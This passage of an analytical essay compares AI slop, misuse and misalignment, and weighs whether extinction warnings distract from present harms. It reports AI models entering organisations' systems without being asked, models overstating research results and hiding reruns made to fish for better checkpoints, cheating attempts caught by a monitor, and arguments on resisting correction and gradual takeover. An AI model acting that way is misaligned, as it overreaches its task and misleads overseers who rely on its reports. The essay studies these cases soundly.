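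He and Govindan found the same economics on the web. About 80 per cent of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 per cent of other sites. The mostly AI-written sites were also less likely to ask readers to subscribe or donate, so they seem to earn money from people who visit once. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs, and each site credited its articles to an invented author.

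The 83 hours are a loss only if the readers got nothing from the item. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube removed 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them. At 30 seconds each, those views would total about 39 million hours. Presumably some viewers enjoyed the videos, and others would have watched something equally trivial instead.

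### Harms at work, in software and in peer review

At work, low-quality AI content often reaches a colleague who can't ignore it. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States about AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month, and each case took them nearly two hours on average to deal with. The researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee.

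These are the recipients' own estimates, and recipients may blame AI for bad work that a colleague did without it. The survey also counts only losses. If a sender saves three hours and a recipient loses two, the company gains an hour even though the recipient is worse off.

Software maintainers have better records, because they investigate each reported security flaw and learn whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used free program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20 per cent of the security reports curl had received that year were AI slop, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. Three or four people each spend half an hour to three hours on a report, so a false one can take 1.5 to 12 hours of skilled work. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports,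 partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

Peer review faces a similar strain. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 entries, compared with about 800 submissions in earlier years. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, publishes submissions under their authors' names and asks for a video in which an author explains the paper. The video shifts some of the work of checking from reviewers back to the person who submits the paper.

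The doubling does not prove that the extra papers are poor. AI can also help researchers prove more theorems and write them up faster, and the committee changed its rules in the same year, which may have affected the number of submissions. To show a fall in quality, someone would have to compare the share of papers with serious errors before and after the doubling.

Extra papers strain reviewers whatever their quality. If three people each spend four hours reviewing a paper, 865 extra papers take more than 10,000 hours.

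### Model collapse

Slop could also damage future AI models, which learn largely from text on the web. In model collapse, models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models, and rare material disappears first. A subject that appears in 1 per cent of texts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. A model that learns only from that sample can't learn the subject, so the subject will be missing from its output and from the next model's training data. Each model's errors also pass to its successors.

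In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text the previous one had written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original human text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

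The severe result therefore depended on replacing human data with model output in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when new model output joins the old data instead. In a simple mathematical model, the error that comes from imperfect data grows as follows over n generations, measured against the first generation:

replacing the data: n

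adding to the data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations, the error is 10 times its first value if developers replace the data, but only about 1.55 times if they add to it. If they keep adding data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image models were consistent with this.

The real web is closer to the second case, since archives such as Common Crawl still hold pages from before ChatGPT. That limits the damage but does not rule it out. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that in some mathematical settings even a small fixed share of model-made data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This result applies to developers who mix real and model-made data without sorting them, whereas AI companies filter their data and check some of the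 generated material, for example by running code. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions of collapse in the research and concluded that developers can readily avoid several of the most alarming scenarios.

Models have kept improving while AI's share of the web has risen to about a quarter, so a general collapse looks unlikely. A gradual shortage of new human knowledge to train on is more plausible. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that models are smart because of what people put on the web without them, and he asked what future models would learn from if people stopped creating such knowledge. Filtering bad text out of a training set wouldn't make up for that shortage.

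### The case for putting it first

The case for putting low-quality AI content first is that the harm is already happening and affects nearly everyone who goes online. Ranking risks by observed harm doesn't require forecasting what a future model might do or guessing how many people would build a weapon if they could.

Campaigners worry most about children. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children and found that the site's algorithm promoted bizarre, often nonsensical AI videos, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026). In one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In an open letter covered by Fortune (2026), 200 organisations urged YouTube to act. The usual defence against slop is to notice that something is wrong and stop watching, which a very young child can't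 do. These reports show that children see such videos, but nobody has yet measured how the videos affect their development.

Slop may also reduce trust in good work. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case. When readers expect machine-written text everywhere, honest writers have to prove they wrote their own work, and an unreliable detector may be the only evidence. No single fake causes this harm, and counts of AI pages largely leave it out.

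Musicians can lose money as well as trust. Many streaming services divide a fixed pool of royalties according to each artist's share of streams, so every stream of an AI track leaves slightly less for everyone else. Deezer avoids part of the problem by not paying for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

### The case against, and the replies

The most important argument against putting slop first is that most of the damage is reversible. A website can delete a bad page, a search engine can rank it lower and a conference can change its rules. The argument is persuasive when slop is compared with a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. It is less convincing for harm to individuals, because they can't recover the hours they lose, and a maintainer who quits an unpaid project in frustration may not come back.

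Platforms also adapt their filters. Deezer has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations and plans to let users remove such music from their searches by the end of 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Its experience is the best evidence that slop is tractable, since AI tracks make up over half of uploads but only a tiny part of genuine listening. However, some of that gap may reflect listeners' tastes rather than filtering.

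Other platforms have found filtering harder. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated content to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with the standard hidden markers that identify it as AI-made, and the platforms labelled only 61 per cent of it. Stricter filters also catch human creators, and Constantin reports that those who never show their faces on camera say YouTube's measures penalise them. Platforms may also not want to filter strictly. YouTube's chief executive has promised to deal with low-quality content but also reported that more than a million channels used AI tools in a single month, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop'* (2026).

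Sceptics also point out that earlier media caused similar alarm. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study in which an American paediatrician concluded that more than half of the children she had examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Around 2010, companies known as content farms paid people small sums to write huge numbers of shallow articles for search engines, and Google responded in 2011 by changing how it ranked pages. These cases are a good reason to distrust claims that a new medium is ruining children or the web. But content farms had to pay a writer for each article, which limited how many they could publish, and AI has nearly removed that limit.

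Finally, better models may produce better content. Graphite already considers AI content as good as human writing, or better, in many cases, though the agency advises companies on online content and so has an interest in the answer. Curl's experience offers some independent support. A few months after complaining about slop, Stenberg praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of real faults in the program and had checked the results before sending them.

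Better writing won't remove the need for that check. A fluent false report takes longer to dismiss than a clumsy one, and He and Govindan's tests suggest that free detectors are worst at finding text from the newest models. As models improve, the average item may therefore get better while the remaining bad items become harder to catch.

How slop compares with the other risks in expected harm depends on figures that nobody has measured. If a billion people each lost one minute a day to it, they would lose about 6 billion hours a year, worth 30 billion dollars at 5 dollars an hour. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people has an expected cost of 100 billion dollars at Jones's value of 10 million dollars a life. Slop would then rank first only if each person lost more than about three minutes a day. At the 100,000 dollars per death implied by Saeri and colleagues'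 threshold, the disaster's expected cost is 1 billion dollars, and slop would rank first if each person lost more than a few seconds a day. If the disaster could kill billions of people, it would outrank slop at either value.

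## How the three risks affect one another

A ranking that estimates each risk's expected harm separately treats the risks as independent. But the risks compete for public attention and can also make one another more or less dangerous, and measures against one can do the same to the others. Some of these links have appeared in real incidents, while others are supported only by argument.

### Shared capabilities

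An AI system needs the same skills to break into a computer network whether a criminal ordered the intrusion or the system strayed beyond its task. An attacker used AI models to automate most of an intrusion reported in November 2025, and in a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations without anyone asking it to.

A safeguard that works whether a person or the AI itself intends the harm can reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment. Suppose AI hacking causes 10 units of expected harm a year through misuse and 6 through misalignment. Training models to refuse criminals might halve the harm from misuse but do nothing about misalignment, which would prevent 5 units. Repairing flaws in widely used software might cut both by 40 per cent, which would prevent 4 units from misuse and 2.4 from misalignment, or 6.4 in total. An analyst who looked only at misuse would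 choose the refusal training, although the repairs would prevent more harm overall.

Such safeguards are especially valuable because a model's tendencies are hard to test. In its assessment of the incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution, but it still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify in advance. Stronger security on the target systems would have helped regardless of why the models entered them.

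The overlap in capabilities has been observed, but nobody has measured how much a single safeguard reduces both risks. Misuse may also make misalignment more dangerous, though this link is more speculative. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues that an AI system would need fewer capabilities to seize power in a world that already had advanced bioweapons and autonomous weapons, particularly if AI-enabled hacking made it hard to keep the system away from them.

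### Safety research that is plausible but wrong

AI developers want AI to do more of their safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's growing role in building new models. Some alignment researchers fear this could let misalignment go unnoticed, even if the AI doing the research has no hidden aims. Training rewards answers that people find convincing, and models may become convincing faster than they become accurate.

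The argument then depends on capability ideas being easier to test than safety ideas. A developer can usually test an idea for making a model more capable within days, and drop it if it fails. A safety method can pass every available test and fail only later, in a more powerful model or in a situation nobody tried. Suppose AI proposes 100 ideas of each kind, and 10 of each work. If tests remove 95 per cent of the bad capability ideas, about 69 per cent of the remaining ones are good. If tests remove only half of the bad safety ideas, 45 bad ones remain alongside the 10 good ones, so only 18 per cent are good.

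Good safety proposals may get lost among many convincing but bad ones. A developer that adopts a bad one may think the problem is solved and go on to build a more powerful system. If that system has harmful goals, people find out too late.

A model can be very good at tasks with quick feedback and poor at tasks without it, which is all the argument requires. This answers critics who say that an AI that produces slop is a weak AI and should be just as bad at helping to build dangerous systems. The critics have a stronger point when they say that developers can talk themselves into a bad safety plan without AI. As with uplift in misuse, the harm AI adds is only the harm that would not have happened without it.

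Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do original research and report it honestly. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

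Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both models recognised this problem in their transcripts but repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

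This is direct evidence that AI can produce convincing but wrong research. It is weaker evidence that such research would fool a developer, since Epoch AI's researchers caught the problems by checking the scores and transcripts. They had a numerical result to check, which much safety research lacks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research questions that have no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with six days and $3,000 of model use, and asked original authors to grade the results. One question, from UK AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from.

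The agents did all the engineering, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be serious in safety research, because a few failed attempts to detect deception don't show that a model is honest.

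Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and their own AI reviewers never accepted the papers in about fifteen rounds of revision. But one outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The study can't show how well AI reviewers judge research, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers.

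The study cannot show what less expert readers would have made of the AI-written papers. The human reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much less dependable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. However, the study's reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped lead the study, call the findings tentative and acknowledge that their known scepticism about explosive AI progress could have influenced how they worked.

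AI has also done safety research that seems to work. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, so raising a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 would count as 75 per cent. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, and the best ones also worked on tests Claude had not seen. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

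These results count against any claim that AI safety research is mostly slop. But the project covered only failures that existing tests can score, and Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. The argument about plausible but wrong research is mainly about problems that existing tests can't score. The project also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

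All three results could soon be out of date. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. So far, researchers have observed AI overstating its results and drawing overly broad conclusions, but none of these studies shows a developer building a dangerous system because the developer trusted such work.

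### Whether lesser harms could add up to a catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how an AI catastrophe could develop gradually. In this scenario, different AI systems cause local harms, which spread through connected parts of society, such as markets and governments. The harms make one another worse and leave society less able to recover. Eventually, a shock that society would otherwise have survived causes a permanent collapse. Most other accounts of an AI catastrophe involve one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

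She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario is a thought experiment and is not evidence that these events are likely.

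Bales divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He calls the result a polycrisis.

He describes four ways some harms could leave society less able to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments, and repeated emergencies can exhaust the institutions that respond to them. Rich people may have little reason to act if their money protects them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

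One harm can make another worse. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100,000 people if the public followed health advice and 300,000 if it did not. If false information raised the chance of the worse outcome from 10 to 20 per cent, expected deaths would rise from 120,000 to 140,000. A count of the direct harm from false information would leave out the 20,000 additional deaths.

The argument is weakest at its last step, from serious, interacting harms to an irreversible catastrophe. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that it can be permanent, since most of them recovered. Connections between countries can also help them recover,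 for example by letting them share vaccines.

Neither paper estimates how probable the catastrophe is, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which harms become critical. Bales calls his paths to existential catastrophe speculative. Because he concentrates on how things could go wrong, he leaves out benefits such as better cyber defence. He also accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

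The individual harms already exist to varying degrees, and COVID-19 showed how one emergency can leave hospitals with little capacity for anything else. So far, only argument supports the full sequence from AI harms to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version in which the outcome is catastrophic but not existential. That version is easier to believe because the damage need not be irreversible.

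Slop plays a small part in either version. Both papers emphasise disinformation, which is a form of misuse, along with surveillance, economic disruption and concentrated power. Carelessly made content could add to the distrust, but neither paper shows that it would add enough to matter.

### When remedies conflict

Restricting access to powerful models can keep them away from criminals, but it also gives more power to those who still have access. Kasirzadeh thinks that sudden catastrophes call for central control, like the rules against nuclear proliferation, whereas accumulating harms call for many separate bodies that monitor different parts of society. She proposes combining the two. Bales suggests making a particular effort to prevent concentrated power, because it is central to the paths to catastrophe he describes.

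This conflict is plausible but has mostly not been observed. Bales notes that a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China, already develop most of the advanced models. He links this to the resources AI requires rather than to safety restrictions, so it isn't evidence that restrictions concentrate power. Restrictions would be more likely to concentrate power if they also kept out independent researchers and people who defend networks, or if nobody could overrule the companies that decided who got access.

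Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued that making an AI system more obedient reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of misuse. This conflict is sharpest when the system's owner misuses it, because the owner doesn't have to get past anyone else's safeguards.

| Situation | The model always obeys its owner | The model follows its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants to do harm | It helps | It can refuse |
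| The model has harmful goals | The owner can correct it | It may resist correction |

A developer can avoid part of this conflict by training a model to refuse harmful tasks but never to resist shutdown or retraining. This protects against a hostile customer, but less so against a hostile owner, who could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Attackers have already used models that followed their instructions, but no one has observed a well-aligned system helping its owner seize lasting power, which is the larger fear.

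Models that reason more reliably would make fewer convincing mistakes in safety research, but they would also be better at building more capable models. Alignment researchers disagree about whether better safety research would be worth having less time before those models arrive.

### What the links do to a ranking

Adding separate estimates of the risks can count the same disaster twice. Suppose an analyst gives a 2 per cent chance to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI and a 3 per cent chance to one caused by AI-made weapons. If both estimates include the same 1 per cent chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe with such a weapon, the total chance of a catastrophe is 4 per cent, not 5.

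Ranking misuse against misalignment also matters less because the two risks involve shared capabilities. Better security and tighter limits on what AI tools can access are worth having whichever risk ranks higher. The ranking matters more for measures that help with only one risk, and most for obedience training, which can reduce one risk and increase the other.

The value of reducing slop depends partly on how much it adds to the larger risks. Suppose misalignment has an expected harm of 100 units, misuse 50 and slop 5. Halving misuse would directly prevent 25 units of harm, and halving slop only 2.5. Halving slop would be as valuable as halving misuse if slop were responsible for 45 of the 150 units of harm from the other two risks, or 30 per cent, but nothing in the evidence suggests so large a share. If slop were responsible for just 3 per cent, halving it would prevent another 2.25 units,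 which would nearly double the value of reducing slop but still leave it in last place.

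## Whether attention to one risk takes attention from another

Critics of extinction warnings argue that the risks are also linked through attention, because time spent on one is not available for the others. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, which Price quotes as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument has four steps:

1. People, newspapers and governments have limited attention.
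2. Talk of human extinction uses up much of it.
3. They therefore neglect the harms that AI already causes.
4. AI companies gain, because they face less pressure over those harms and their products look more powerful.

"Attention" here can mean the public's worry, money and researchers' time, or legislation. Evidence about one does not settle whether the risks compete for the others. A person can worry about extinction and fraud at once, but a researcher who spends a year on one can't also spend it on the other, and a legislature has time for a limited number of bills.

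### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The argument returned to the news in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

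Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. By the next day Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

AI researchers had issued such warnings for years without this response. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026) gives several reasons for the change: AI companies are much richer than they were in 2023, people know more about the companies' conduct and the cost of data centres, and 2026 had already brought many headlines about models going rogue.

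Many readers took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Coxon had written in his own post that "this is not a marketing stunt", according to a broadcast transcript from TPT, a public television station. He also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That is good evidence that he was sincere, but the companies could still benefit, since a sincere warning can impress investors too.

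### What the critics argued

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that fraud, deepfakes and breaches of copyright need urgent legislation, and that claims about extinction may obscure these dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Such claims may also help sell the technology by making it sound very powerful.

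Ball also argues that stories about rogue machines could lead people to blame the software instead of the company. News reports said that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the company had switched off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. This objection would apply even if people had unlimited time for every AI risk. Ball went further in October, arguing in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had been setting the terms of the debate for years.

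Branko Marcetic's Jacobin article *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) illustrates a present danger with a story from CNN. In the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely listed components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials checked the report and called off the operation. Marcetic concludes that AI is dangerous now because it makes mistakes and people rush to use it anyway.

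The example shows that an ordinary error can bring a catastrophe closer, but it is weaker evidence that attention to one risk takes attention from another. It is persuasive mainly because of a war that did not happen, so it relies on the same concern with unlikely, extreme outcomes as extinction warnings. CNN also published the story ten days after Coxon's post, so the extinction debate did not keep it out of the news.

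Merchant thinks that AI will not exterminate humanity and that people should worry about the companies building it. He has long accused the industry of "doom marketing", or using talk of catastrophe to impress investors, customers and governments. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour similarly reads industry insiders' warnings as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

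But Merchant also suggests that the fear of extinction may help the movement against AI companies. Twelve days later he was gloomier, arguing in *How the stories about all-powerful AI are swallowing the world* (Merchant, 2026) that the extinction story was winning and left Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make enormous profits. The two effects are compatible, because the same warning may lead an investor to see a product worth owning and a voter to agree with the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

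Some evidence counts against Merchant's more hopeful suggestion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigns warning of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Their work came out ten months before Coxon resigned, so the reaction to him may be an exception. If they are right, the distraction argument is also weaker, because warnings that don't hold people's attention can't take much of it from other risks.

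### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the main test of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

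The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits by how capable AI was of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate risks, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated these risks lower than the control group did.

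| Rating after the extinction headlines | Experiment | Scale | Change from control | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
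| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests, because a researcher who runs many tests will find some striking results by luck. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

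The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not reliably make people less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made AI seem slightly more capable of causing those too. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value just above the usual threshold for significance. This fall did not recur in the third experiment, where the p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall that large looks unlikely there. Chance could explain the difference, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A change of method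 could also explain it, because people in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while people in the third rated every statement.

These experiments measured public worry soon after people saw five headlines, so they don't show the effect of weeks of coverage or how funders and legislators behave. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale and could give every risk a high score, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

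No independent team appears to have published a replication of Hoes and Gilardi's result in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, covers a similar subject but is not a replication. A September review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still relies on the original result, citing it as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether distraction occurs in funding, expertise and regulation.

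### Whether people have a finite pool of worry

The first step of the distraction argument resembles an older hypothesis in psychology, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more concern about one threat means less about others. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), Weber warned that campaigners raising concern about global warming should take care not to lower concern about other risks.

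The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test because a frightening new threat arrived almost overnight. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Over the same period, the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent.

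Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell as COVID-19 drew more attention and worry, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles and found that when COVID-19 received more attention, so did the economy and unemployment, while climate change and terrorism received less. A dominant story seems to draw attention away from unrelated subjects and towards related ones. Talk of human extinction from AI might therefore lead reporters to pay more attention to AI fraud and AI errors, though nobody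 has shown that it does.

Concern about one risk sometimes reduces concern about another. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analysed survey data from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. The study adapted a model that ecologists use for species that eat or compete with one another, so that the level of each concern could make another grow or shrink. More concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, but more concern about the environment often increased concern about the economy. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts, and describes the evidence on whether one worry displaces another as mixed.

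If everyday worries tend to displace more distant ones, as Sotis's result suggests, fear of losing a job to AI is more likely to reduce fear of extinction than the other way round. This is a different danger from the one the critics describe. But none of this research was about AI, and the extinction within ten years that Coxon and Hubinger describe may not feel distant.

### Money, researchers and law

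The institutional parts of the argument have received more philosophical analysis than measurement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has the four effects listed in the table, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

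| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, generative AI funding grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can serve both causes |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly, but many others take part | Their existing wealth and power explain it better | It could, if they win self-regulation |
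| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | It could, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. They also reject the assumption that attention is always zero-sum, citing earlier work that found interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk increased. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data helps with present harms but may do little against existential risk.

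Their analysis is useful mainly because it separates the steps in the argument, each of which could be wrong. Some of its evidence is now dated. The finding that companies rarely steer debate towards future risks should be rechecked because, by Merchant's account, leaders of AI companies encouraged discussion of extinction in September. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a position in this debate.

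*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that speculative risks divert funding and policy attention from observable ones such as job losses and bias. A fall in the share of funding for present harms is not enough to show that they lost money. Suppose funders spend 20 million dollars on present harms and 10 million on extinction risk, then spend 25 million and 35 million after a wave of warnings about extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 67 to 42 per cent, but the amount has risen by a quarter. Whether the warnings took money away depends on what funders would have spent without them. If they would have spent 30 million on present harms, the warnings reduced that spending by 5 million.

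Researchers' time is harder to expand than money because training a specialist takes years, so it is more plausible that one risk draws researchers away from another than that it draws donors away, at least at first. But *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook addiction to AI and the loss of skills, attributes the current allocation of effort partly to legal compliance and commercial incentives. A company works on hate speech, for example, because the law requires it to and because users dislike hate speech. On this account, a harm can be neglected even if nobody talks about extinction, though the paper leaves measuring each influence to future research.

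On law, Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that lawmakers can deal with present harms while people around them talk about extinction. They can't show how many other bills on present harms went unwritten for lack of time, and they all predate Coxon's resignation. A better test would compare the number of hearings and bills on fraud, deepfakes and similar harms after September 2026 with the earlier trend.

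### The reverse complaint

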